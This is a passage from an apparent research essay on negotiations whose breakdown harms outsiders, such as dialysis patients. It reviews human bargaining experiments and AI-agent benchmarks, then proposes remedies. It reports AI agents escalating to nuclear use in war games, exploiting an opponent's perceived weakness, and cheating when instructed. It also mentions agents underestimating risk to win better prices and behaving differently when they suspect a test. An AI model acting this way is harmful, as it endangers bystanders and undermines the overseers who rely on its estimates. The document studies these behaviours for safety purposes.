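In the sessions described so far, the most a bystander could lose from a rejection was the share the proposer had offered, and with a $12 payment the bystander usually gained. The patients were in a very different position. People who don't care much whether a stranger gets a windfall might still hesitate to hurt that stranger.

Kagel and Wolfe tested this in a second experiment with 21 people. Everyone started with $15, and the bystander lost $10 of it if the responder rejected the offer. With a typical offer of $4 to each, a rejection cost the responder $4 and the bystander $14. Responders rejected 14% of offers, a little less than before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for offer size.

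Only 14 of the 21 were possible responders, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Kagel and Wolfe's regression allows a rough estimate of how large the effect might have been. On their best estimate, the threat to the bystander increased responders' willingness to accept about as much as adding 30 cents to a $3 offer. A rejection left the bystander about $14.50 worse off than the average across all sessions of the first experiment. Giving up 30 cents to spare the bystander that loss corresponds to a weight of about 0.02 on the bystander's money. Given the statistical uncertainty, the weight could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.065.

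Those weights are small, but the patients stand to lose 900. A weight of 0.02 would lower the critical risk from 6% to about 5.1%, and a weight of 0.065 would lower it to 3.8%. So the experiment rules out responders who cared about the bystander nearly as much as themselves, but its results are consistent with both complete indifference and a concern that would cut the accepted risk by a third. The calculation assumes that people give each dollar of a stranger's loss the same weight, however large the loss.

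Responders may also have been angry. Kagel and Wolfe suggest that people might be willing to harm the bystander to punish a proposer who has insulted them with a low offer. An agent in the dialysis talks stands firm to get a better price, whereas a responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game is certain to get nothing. The game therefore tests whether concern for a bystander restrains people who want to punish someone. That concern could have a stronger or weaker effect on people who are gambling for a gain.

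### Does it matter who gets the money?

Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, ran a similar experiment with 90 people, 30 in each role. The proposer offered the responder a whole-dollar split of $10. The third player got nothing if the responder accepted, and $0, $5 or $10, depending on the version, if the responder rejected. Each group of participants played all three versions five times each, which gave 150 decisions per version.

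Responders rejected offers more often when rejection gave the third player $5 than when it gave that player $0 or $10. Neither generosity nor envy explains this pattern. Participants always played the $10 version first and the $5 version last, so they may have become more willing to reject over time. The comparison between $0 and $10 is more informative. In the $10 version, a responder could give a stranger $10 by rejecting a $1 offer, but the rejection rate was not significantly different from that in the $0 version, where rejection benefited nobody.

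In a second set of games, Bereby-Meyer and Niederle had the proposer divide the $10 between the responder and the third player and keep nothing. If the responder rejected, those two got nothing and the proposer received $0, $5 or $10. Responders accepted low offers more readily when a rejection would have paid the proposer $5 or $10. They were also much less likely to reject when the money would go to the proposer than when it would go to the third player. Responders evidently did notice another player's income when that player had made them a bad offer.

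One version of these games comes close to a breakdown that hurts only an outsider. The proposer earned $0 whether the responder accepted or rejected, so rejecting a low offer could not punish the proposer. It cost the responder the offer and cost the third player, who had done nothing, the rest of the $10, as much as $9. Some responders rejected anyway, and did so significantly more often than in the versions where the proposer stood to gain. They may have resented the third player's larger share, or they may have been annoyed with the proposer and rejected the offer without thinking about who would lose money.

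#### Generosity and spite in the same experiment

People can care about a bystander in opposite ways, and averaging their choices can hide the difference. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, could detect it because they asked each responder to mark in advance every offer they would accept. The experiment, in Vienna, had 22 proposers and 44 responders. Each proposer and two responders divided about $20, and either responder could reject the offer and leave the proposer with nothing.

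The three versions differed in what one responder's rejection did to the other responder's share. The rejection wiped out that share, left it unchanged, or added the rejected money to it. On average, responders accepted 55% of the possible offers in the first two versions and 63% in the third. The prospect of destroying the other responder's income apparently didn't deter people from rejecting offers. They became more reluctant to reject only when doing so would have made the other responder richer, which looks more like envy than concern for that person.

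But individual answers varied more than that. About half of the responders set a minimum for themselves and ignored the other's share. Among the rest, some rejected offers that gave the other responder too little, and some rejected offers that gave the other too much. A company that picked its negotiator at random from this group could get someone who would give something up to protect the patients, or someone who would never think of them. Unlike the patients, though, the other responder could also reject the offer. Everyone also played the versions in the same order, so the higher acceptance rate in the third might partly reflect practice.

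### Agreeing at a third person's expense

In the ultimatum games, responders decided alone. Two negotiators also have to guess what the other will do, which can keep them from acting on their concern for a third party. Bland and Nikiforakis (2015), in *Coordination with third-party externalities*, studied a game in which two players earn money only if they make the same choice. Bradley (2015) gives the payoffs in *Communication and Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*, a student thesis that Nikiforakis supervised. In each cell, the first two numbers are for the players and the third is for a person who makes no decision.

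| | Second player chooses L | Second player chooses H |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses L | 5, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First player chooses H | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 7, z |

The players can't talk beforehand. Each earns 2 more if they settle on H instead of L, and the third person's payoff changes from 4 to z. Bland and Nikiforakis varied z, so H sometimes hurt the third person and sometimes helped.

Players were more willing to give up income to avoid causing a third person a large harm than to avoid causing a small harm or to bring about a large benefit. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on ultimatum games in which the third person gains from a rejection, because people may care more about a stranger's losses than about a stranger's gains. But when the players' own incentives favored the harmful option, many of them appeared to ignore the third person, even if the harm was large and the group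 as a whole ended up poorer.

The summary of the earlier working paper, Bland and Nikiforakis's *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities* (2013), describes the effect on decisions as "limited" and says that a large majority of participants would take a slightly higher income even if this caused substantial inequality and waste. The published version leads with the significant effect and says that "many" ignored the third person. The two accounts are compatible, because a larger harm can change the minds of a noticeable minority while most people carry on as before. The published paper puts more weight on how choices respond to the harm, while the working paper puts more on how many people still cause it, which is probably the more important question for the person harmed.

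#### Why people who care may still choose the harmful option

Before playing the game, participants in Bradley's study chose between the two outcomes without having to match anyone. Bland and Nikiforakis used a similar task, and they report in both versions of their paper that people who were considerate in that task often acted as if they were selfish when they had to coordinate.

For example, suppose choosing H costs the third person 12, so that z is −8, and let q be the chance that the other player chooses L. A player who cares only about money gets 5q on average from L and 7(1 − q) from H, so L is better for that player only if q is above 7/12, or about 58%.

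Suppose the player gives the third person's payoff a weight of w. The outcome where both choose L is then worth 5 + 4w, and the one where both choose H is worth 7 − 8w, so the player prefers that both choose L if w is above 1/6. But a player with that preference may still do better by choosing H. With a weight of 0.5, the two outcomes are worth 7 and 3, yet L is the better choice only if q is above 30%.

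Bradley reports that in the 2013 version, only 20% of participants picked the kinder outcome for a harm of this size when they didn't have to coordinate. A player who expected one in five of the others to choose L would need a weight above about 0.64 to choose L. Anyone with a weight between 0.17 and 0.64 would prefer the kinder outcome but do better by choosing H.

Two negotiators could get stuck in the same way if each is willing to give something up to protect the patients but assumes the other isn't. If neither wants to be the only one making sacrifices, both may act as if they didn't care about the patients.

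The evidence on whether talking helps is mixed. Bradley ran the game with 90 students in Abu Dhabi, with a harm of 10. Without communication, 50% of the players chose L, compared with 48% when one player could send the other a short message. Players who received a message followed it about 90% of the time, whether it proposed L or H. Going along with a partner who proposed H earned them 7, while choosing L would have left everyone with nothing. The study had few independent observations, and nearly half of the students had picked the kinder outcome in the individual task, far more than in Bland and Nikiforakis's sample. Bradley points out that many of them already knew each other.

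*Gender, beliefs, and coordination with externalities* (Cason, Gangadharan and Grossman, 2022) reports a larger experiment with 336 people, in which three players could chat for a minute before choosing. If they all made the selfish choice, each earned 7 and an outsider lost 16. If they all made the kinder choice, each earned 5 and the outsider gained 4. If their choices differed, the players and the outsider all got nothing. A group was about 30 percentage points more likely to choose the kinder split for each additional member who had picked it when deciding alone. Groups of women also made the kinder choice up to 18 percentage points more often than groups of men, after allowing for their individual preferences.

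This suggests that who negotiates can matter a great deal to outsiders, at least when the negotiators can talk openly. But in all of these coordination games, the harm comes from reaching an agreement. If the players fail to agree, the third person gets 0, which is less than the kinder agreement brings but more than the harmful one does. In the dialysis talks, an agreement on either price keeps the patients safe, and only a failure to agree harms them. Fear of failing to agree pushes the laboratory players towards the harmful choice, but it would push the dialysis agents towards a deal that protects the patients.

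### Harm from real labour disputes

None of these experiments put a bystander at serious risk, but real disputes sometimes do. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Morris Kleiner matched records of nurses' strikes in New York State with hospital records and found that patients admitted during a strike were more likely to die in hospital. They adjusted for differences between hospitals and for how ill the patients were, because hospitals may turn away easier cases during a strike, which would raise the death rate even if the care stayed the same.

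Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas studied a long labour dispute at a Bridgestone/Firestone tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, in the 1990s. Tyres made there during the dispute failed more often than those the plant made before or after it, and more often than tyres from other plants. The victims were drivers who may never have heard of the dispute, and some of the tyres failed years after they left the factory.

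Both studies are evidence that a bargaining failure can hurt outsiders, but neither measures how much the negotiators cared about those outsiders. Even negotiators who counted every patient's loss in full would sometimes end up with a strike, just as such agents occasionally fail to agree in the contest of nerve. A researcher who saw only the strikes and the deaths that followed couldn't tell how much the negotiators had cared. The researcher would also need data on negotiations that ended peacefully and on what each side believed it was risking. The managers and workers in Decatur, for example, may not have foreseen that their dispute would lead to dangerous tyres, in which case they couldn't have taken that harm into account.

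## What AI agents do when failure is costly to others

Researchers cannot rerun a real labour dispute with more or fewer people at risk, but they can put an AI model through the same dispute thousands of times while changing one detail. In most of the experiments below, however, the players themselves bear the losses from a failure. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how agents treat their own losses than of how they would treat losses to patients.

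### Two players and a crash

In the game of *chicken*, two players each choose whether to yield or stand firm. A player does best by standing firm while the other yields, but if both stand firm, they crash, which is the worst result for each. The game is like the contest of nerve, except that each player decides only once.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, 379 of them versions of chicken. They had GPT-5.1 turn entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into short first-person stories, each based on one of six simple games with payoffs from −10 to 10. A model read each player's story separately and chose an action for that player, so in effect it played against a copy of itself. The two choices produced the socially optimal outcome 61% of the time overall, 77% in chicken and 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

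"Socially optimal" here means the highest total payoff for the two players. Patients, users and workers appear in many of the stories, but the total doesn't include their losses. In one scenario, two psychiatrists recruit patients for a drug trial, and each can either explain the risks properly or pressure people to sign. The patients could suffer lasting harm, but the scenario assigns payoffs only to the psychiatrists.

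A bystander to a game of chicken is safe as long as at least one player yields, which the 77% doesn't quite measure. According to the benchmark's other measures, both players yielded in about 77% of the chicken scenarios and exactly one did in 13%. The remaining 10% were crashes or answers that the researchers couldn't use. This share was 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 21% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 42% for Alibaba's small Qwen3 8B.

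The models seem to have yielded mainly to protect themselves. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the best joint outcome in 87% of the chicken scenarios but only 8% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, where a player always does better by betraying the other and never gets the worst result by doing so. When Cobben and colleagues told six of the models that the other side intended to yield, the models often stood firm, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%. Models that had been yielding out of consideration would have had no reason to stop.

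*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including an ordinary and a high-stakes version of chicken. The games had neutral labels and no stories, and a crash lowered only the players' own scores. Twenty models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. But the index combines both versions of chicken with two games about communication, so it doesn't show whether any model took fewer risks when the penalty for a crash was larger.

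The same models cooperated at very different rates, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. So most models avoided risk to themselves, but their willingness to give something up for another player depended heavily on which company had trained them. Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash series. A hospital operator that upgraded its negotiating agent could end up with one that treats others very differently.

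The operator also couldn't judge from a model's record of cooperation how hard it would bargain. Affonso found that the models that cooperated most in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand any less than the others when dividing a sum of money.

### Knowing the odds without acting on them

The formula for the critical risk assumes that an agent becomes more careful as its possible loss grows. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* by changing the probability of a disaster. Six players started with 40 units each and could pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining savings with probability p. Only the players were at risk.

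If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk. The group therefore does better by meeting the target only if p is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice paid better at a given risk, but their contributions in the game barely changed. When scripted partners contributed nothing, the target was out of reach and the sensible choice was to keep all the money, but no model did.

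These models were generous, but apparently more out of habit than because they had weighed the danger to the patients. An agent that habitually yields would be good for the patients, but it might yield just as readily if a failed deal wouldn't hurt them. An agent that habitually stands firm might not soften even if failure would harm them severely.

The models' contributions at zero risk depended partly on the instructions. The original prompt never stated a goal, and it described the shared pool as a "climate account". Models still contributed at zero risk when such phrases were replaced with neutral ones, but most contributed less when the prompt also said that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Even then, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk.

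### Does it help to mention the victims?

Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories from their scenarios and showed the models only the payoffs, with the options labelled "Action A" and "Action B". Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached the best joint outcome in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, but never reached it when shown only the payoffs. In chicken, the average result hardly changed. The reason may be that the prospect of a crash is enough to restrain a model in chicken, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma a model needs something in the story to restrain it.

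The agents may be responding to the people who would suffer, but the stories also mention regulators, reputations and professional duties. Another version kept the stories and added the payoffs as explicit numbers. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of socially optimal outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, although the victims were still in the text. Several models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family changed a lot, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed.

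Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, compared neutral and morally framed versions of two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and one in which players contribute to a common fund. In one moral framing, two AI companies choose whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. In another, two manufacturers choose between a cheap household cleaner that harms the environment and a safer one. In the third, business partners can misreport their earnings to each other. The prompts gave the agents no explicit goal, and the users and the environment had no payoffs of their own.

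All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions, and their average rose from about 17% to 41%. GPT-4o went from 20% to 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B from 0% to 8%. Describing a harm can change what an agent does even if the agent itself loses nothing. An operator might get more careful bargaining by telling its agent that patients depend on the deliveries.

It is less clear how much of the increase came from concern for outsiders. The averages combine all three stories, and the victim in the third is the other player rather than an outsider. A phrase like "privacy-violating user data" also makes it fairly obvious which choice is the respectable one. The stories vary the kind of harm but not its size, so they don't show whether an agent would hold back more if 900 patients were at risk than if nine were.

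### An agent that gets only part of the benefit

The hospital operator bears the full cost when its agent yields, but most of the benefit of avoiding a stoppage goes to others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studied a game with the same imbalance. Malenfant could vary exactly how much of the benefit an agent received, but the possible victim is another agent in the team, so the game doesn't test concern for outsiders.

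Each agent has a case with one hidden unsafe option, which only another agent can discover. An agent can do a task of its own, worth 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee k to check its partner's case. In the controlled version, a script plays the partner. The team always succeeds if the agent checks and always fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a share α of it. Checking is therefore better for the agent if

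α > 0.35 + k.

If checking has a fee of 0.10, the agent gains from it only if its share is above 45%. The two players together gain from checking if the fee is below 0.65, regardless of the agent's share.

Malenfant tested each model on 3,015 decisions with different shares and fees. Three of the five models switched to checking close to the point where it became profitable for them. The table shows how often they checked when doing so cost them 0.05, made no difference to them, or earned them 0.05.

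| Model | Costs the agent 0.05 | Makes no difference | Earns the agent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

These results allow a rough estimate of the weight, w, that an agent gave to its partner's share of the reward. An agent with weight w switches where α + w(1 − α) = 0.35 + k. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point was 0.013 away from the selfish one. With a fee of 0.10, that difference implies a weight of only about 0.02, which happens to match the best estimate for the people who could reject an offer at a bystander's expense.

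Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking left it worse off, although it had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3% of them. That is far more than the 14.8% in the table, so it must have helped more often when helping lowered its own payoff by more than 0.05. If it had given its partner's reward a fixed weight, it would have helped less often when its own loss was larger. In some of their written explanations, the two models acknowledged the loss and wrote that keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice came first.

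But Fable 5's generosity didn't carry over to the full game, in which both agents were AI models and could pass warnings to each other. There it checked 56% of the time when checking was free, 6% when the fee was 0.15, and never when the fee was 0.40. Both agents would have gained by checking for each other at any fee below 0.30. So a developer who had tested Fable 5 only against the scripted partner would have badly misjudged how it behaved with another AI model.

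### Simulated nuclear crises

The war game in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, is the closest of these experiments to brinkmanship. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one. The options ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a leader's choice with a more drastic one, and the other side couldn't tell. The leaders therefore faced a danger that neither fully controlled, as in Schelling's account.

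In 329 turns of play, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under severe pressure. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and Payne concludes that the norm against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models.

Deadlines also mattered, and the dialysis contract has one. GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game and a third of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline.

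A knockout decided 18 of the 21 games, and the final balance of status between the two states decided the others. Both ways of winning depend on how the two states compare, so harm to a third country doesn't affect a leader's score. Payne mainly studied deception, forecasting and self-knowledge rather than the weight models gave to civilian deaths. One model reasoned, for example, that its rival might read a signal "as weakness, which we can exploit". The games are good evidence that models can refuse to concede when the aim is to beat an opponent, but they don't show what the models would do if civilian deaths counted against them.

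In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They asked eight models to advise a state in 76 escalation scenarios, with five options from "no escalation" to using nuclear weapons. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and most of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of recommending actual use, at only 1.9% of its answers, and also the highest rate of recommending no escalation, at 58%.

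The two studies don't really contradict each other. A model in the benchmark gives one piece of advice, with no opponent who responds and no earlier threats to follow through on. Its mildest option is to avoid escalating, which is easier than conceding. The benchmark also has no payoffs, so the model has no points to win and nobody's losses are scored. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but it would be a mistake to predict its behaviour in a long standoff from its answers to single questions.

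The advice was also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models also recommended them more often when the prompt said that the state's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

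### Trained concern or instructions to win

One reading of these results is that training on human values leads agents to consider outsiders' interests without being asked. The morally framed games support this best, since the agents had no stated goal and still gave up some of their own payoff when a story mentioned privacy or pollution. Fable 5's behaviour with a scripted partner also fits, although it benefited a teammate rather than an outsider. But some models paid to prevent a disaster that had zero probability, so not every kind act can be taken as concern for its consequences.

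The other reading is that an instruction to win overrides whatever concern the models have for others. When the prompt made the player's own cash the only goal, most models gave away less money for nothing in return. Showing the payoffs as numbers made several models more selfish, even though the victims were still in the story. Köbis and colleagues' finding that AI agents usually cheated when told to also supports this reading. Payne's war games are weaker support than they seem, because every game had a winner, so there is no comparison with games in which the models had no one to beat.

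Both readings are probably right about some models in some settings. Compared with an agent told only to get a good price, a hospital operator's agent would probably be more careful if its instructions mentioned the patients and less careful if they emphasized the operator's profit. The choice of model could easily matter as much as either change in the instructions. None of this gives a value for w, the weight on the outside loss, so we can't say whether an agent would accept a 6% risk to the patients or only a 0.6% risk.

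### An experiment that changes only the outside loss

None of these experiments varied how much outsiders would lose while keeping the agents' own payoffs fixed. An experiment that did could use the dialysis case almost unchanged. The agent would bargain for the hospital operator against a script playing the manufacturer, so it wouldn't have to guess what its opponent would do. It would choose between yielding and standing firm, with the usual payoffs, and would be told the probability that standing firm stops the deliveries. The researcher would raise that probability until the agent yields, which gives its critical risk, and then repeat the test with a different loss for the patients.

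The table shows the critical risk that a risk-neutral agent would have if it gave the patients' loss different weights.

| Patients' loss | Weight of 0 | Weight of 0.02 | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 90 | 6% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 900 | 6% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 9,000 | 6% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.07% |

The researcher can also work backwards from the agent's choices. If p* is the risk at which the agent switches to yielding, its weight on the patients' loss is

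w = [(W − S)/p* − (W + D)] / E.

An agent that switches at 4% when the patients stand to lose 900 gives their loss a weight of (150 − 100)/900, or about 0.06. The largest loss is the most useful for detecting a small weight. With a loss of 900, an agent with a weight of 0.02 behaves almost like one that ignores the patients, but with a loss of 9,000 it accepts only about a third of the risk that the other agent would.

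Half of the runs would only describe the negotiation to the agent, and the other half would also instruct it to maximise the operator's gain. Both would state the patients' loss. Suppose that loss is 900. If the agent yields at 0.6% without the instruction and at 6% with it, the instruction has overridden its concern for the patients. If it yields at 0.6% either way, its concern survives the instruction. If it yields at 6% either way, it was ignoring the patients' loss even without the instruction.

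An agent that doesn't respond to the size of the patients' loss could also be ignoring the size of every loss. The researcher should therefore vary the operator's loss too. If that loss falls from 90 to 9 and the patients have nothing at stake, a risk-neutral agent's critical risk should rise from 6% to about 32%. If the agent still switches at the same risk, its indifference to the size of the patients' loss isn't evidence that it cares less about them than about the operator. Separate questions about which option has the higher payoff would show whether the agent understood the numbers.

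An agent might also become more cautious just because a large number appears in the prompt. To check for this, some runs could attach the same 900 to something harmless, such as leaflets that would go to waste. Because models often give different answers to the same question, each version would need many repetitions and several wordings.

A prompt that states a huge loss to patients might also look like a test, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Cobben and colleagues checked the written reasoning of ten models and found signs of such suspicion in only 0.34% of cases, but a model might suspect a test without writing it down. Putting the loss in a routine document, such as a delivery schedule for 3, 30 or 300 patients, would make it less conspicuous. It would also show whether an agent takes account of a harm that nobody has pointed out to it, which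 is closer to the situation where an operator asks only for a good price.

A second stage could replace the script with another AI agent and let the danger build hour by hour. It would take a few hundred contests per version to distinguish the 3.1% breakdown rate of agents that ignore the patients from the 0.3% rate of agents that count them in full. That would be expensive with human negotiators but not with AI agents; Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers for their benchmark.

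## Ways to make outsiders' losses count

Suppose such an experiment showed that both companies' agents ignore the patients. In the contest of nerve, where the danger continues until one agent yields, the patients would then lose 27.8 on average at every renewal. Remedies can change what the agents count, how much risk they may take, what their principals must pay, or what a breakdown does to the patients. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the contest's symmetric equilibrium, in which nobody knows beforehand which agent will yield.

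### Adding the outside loss to the agent's goals

The most direct remedy is to raise w, the weight that an agent gives to the patients' loss. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did something similar with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Leaving aside a discount for delay, their agent maximises

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (the expected future reward of others).

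They call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. If α₁ is 1, α₂ plays the part of w.

In one experiment, two agents in a small grid world each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. With an α₂ of zero, the first agent didn't return the key after using it, and scored −24 while the other scored −123. Returning it would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so the first agent returned it whenever α₂ was above 1/90. With an α₂ above 1, it let the other agent go first, which shifted 8 points from its own score to the other's without changing the total.

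The hospital's agent would need a larger weight, because a stoppage might not happen. At a 2% risk, yielding leaves the agent 4 worse off on average and the patients 18 better off, so the agent yields only if its weight is above 4/18, or about 0.22. Too much weight also causes waste. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent with a weight of 10 on a neighbour's interests pays 50 for a fence to save flowers worth 20 to her.

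#### Estimating the loss

Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has a probability distribution over what others value. They don't explain how to get one, and they point out that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales.

The risk an agent accepts also depends on how it summarises its uncertainty about outsiders' losses. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the patients would lose 100, because other hospitals could take them in, and a 10% chance that they would lose 8,100. The average loss is 900, which gives the same critical risk as before, 0.6%. An agent that planned for the worst case, as in one of Alamdari and colleagues' variants, would accept a risk of only 0.07%, while one that used the most likely loss would accept 3%.

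Another variant penalises the agent only for making others worse off, so it needs a baseline. Alamdari and colleagues compare the result with the situation at the start. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so inaction never brings a penalty. That baseline would be a bad choice for the dialysis talks, because an agent that let them lapse would count as harming nobody, even though the deliveries would stop.

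Another approach is to measure outsiders' *empowerment*, which is roughly how much their own actions affect what happens next. This avoids having to estimate what they want. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants to help one user in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and goal. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. In the worst layouts, they did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

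Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's goal, with the same weight as the user's. In 106 layouts where an assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also considerably reduced the user's reward, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for choosing the weights. Empowerment seems a better measure of harm to someone whose path is blocked than to someone who misses a medical treatment.

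A company would also have to check that its agent acts on the new goal. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures what language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals, and reports that their choices appear to differ from the preferences they state. The risk at which an agent yields is therefore better evidence of its goal than what it says about patients.

#### Adopting the term alone

If only the hospital's agent counts the patients' losses, and both agents expect the one with more to lose to back down, the hospital's agent yields at once. The table shows the companies' average results under that expectation, including only their own gains and losses. It assumes that each agent counts the patients' losses either fully or not at all.

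| | Manufacturer's agent counts the patients | Manufacturer's agent ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent counts the patients | 6.7 each | Hospital operator 4, manufacturer 10 |
| Hospital's agent ignores them | Hospital operator 10, manufacturer 4 | 4 each |

The companies do better if both agents count the patients' losses than if neither does, because the agents yield sooner and waste less of the prize. But each company would prefer that only the other's agent counted them. An operator that is the first to have its agent count them still averages 4, the same as in a standoff between two indifferent agents, while its supplier gains 6.

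In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges suggests that AI developers could agree beforehand on compatible features, such as how they reward their systems in training. Developers may find it easier to agree than their systems would, because developers know less about which arrangement favours whom. But Torges doesn't think agreement is guaranteed, especially if developers choose at the same time.

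In Torges's simple model, both developers would rather match than not, so neither gains by breaking an agreement. The dialysis companies are in a harder position because, once the hospital's agent counts the patients' losses, the manufacturer gains 3.3 by deleting those losses from its own agent's goals. An agreement between them would therefore need someone to inspect both agents.

### Capping the risk

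A principal or regulator could instead cap the risk of breakdown that an agent may run. If the danger is 1% per hour and the cap is 1% per negotiation, the agent has to yield after about an hour. The contest ends as soon as either side yields, so a cap on one agent limits the danger from both. The cap works even if each agent wrongly expects the other to yield, a mistake that would otherwise make breakdown certain.

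The cap has to cover the whole negotiation. A 1% limit on each hour's risk would change nothing here, because the agents could hold out for days without exceeding it.

A cap on risk also stays the same when the prize grows. If winning were worth 22 instead of 10, an agent that counted the patients in full would accept a 1.8% risk instead of 0.6%, while a cap of 0.6% would still limit it to that level. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a limit on harm to others first and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. It contrasts this with work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which the assigned task comes first and the agent reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. Under that second approach, an agent that could give up at most 1 for the patients' sake could never yield in the dialysis talks, because yielding instead of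 winning means giving up 6.

Choosing a sensible cap still requires an estimate of the outsiders' loss. At a 1% risk, the patients lose 9 on average if they stand to lose 900, but 90 if they stand to lose 9,000.

Someone also has to estimate the risk, and the agent is poorly suited to doing so. Training that rewards good prices can also reward underestimating the danger. An agent that estimates a 5% risk at 0.5% will hold out for longer and often get a better price, so its principal profits from the mistake too.

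*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces a fixed penalty for side effects with one that adjusts as results come in, and gives formal guarantees on how often an agent breaks its limit. Calibration is harder when the event is rare. A regulator would need to see 299 renewals in a row without a breakdown to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%. It would probably learn faster by tracking near misses, for example by recording how many hours of fluid were left when the companies signed. It could get that figure from stock and delivery records instead of relying on the agent's estimate.

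### Making principals liable

If the companies have to compensate patients for their losses, an agent loyal to its company will count the payment among the company's costs. The table gives the patients' average loss before any compensation.

| What each company must pay after a breakdown | Probability of breakdown | Patients' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1% | 27.8 |
| 100, because it has nothing more | 1.5% | 13.7 |
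| Half of the patients' loss | 0.55% | 4.9 |
| All of the patients' loss | 0.30% | 2.7 |

The probability that breakdown comes first depends on the total that the two agents count, regardless of how the companies share it. If one company owed all 900 and the other nothing, the probability would still be 0.55%. A court could therefore divide the blame wrongly without weakening deterrence. But if that division made everyone expect the liable company to back down, the company would keep getting a worse price because of its caution.

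If each company owes the full amount, together they pay 1,800 for a harm of 900. Patients who received all of it would profit from a breakdown, at least on paper, so the state might have to keep half. Money may also be a poor substitute for treatment that keeps someone alive, which is a reason to care more about the second column than about compensation.

#### Who would owe the money

The companies can settle by contract which of them bears a cost. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a stranger harmed outside the contract's terms has to rely on the common law, which may offer no remedy. It also says the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examines how English law applies to new technology, hasn't settled how such contracts interact with negligence, agency and vicarious liability (one party's liability for another's wrongs) in cases with several AI agents.

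Patients might also sue an agent's developer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two routes that legal scholars have suggested. Product liability would apply if the agent's design was defective, and under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, a court could take away profits the developer made unjustly at others' expense. But the paper also notes that no established doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

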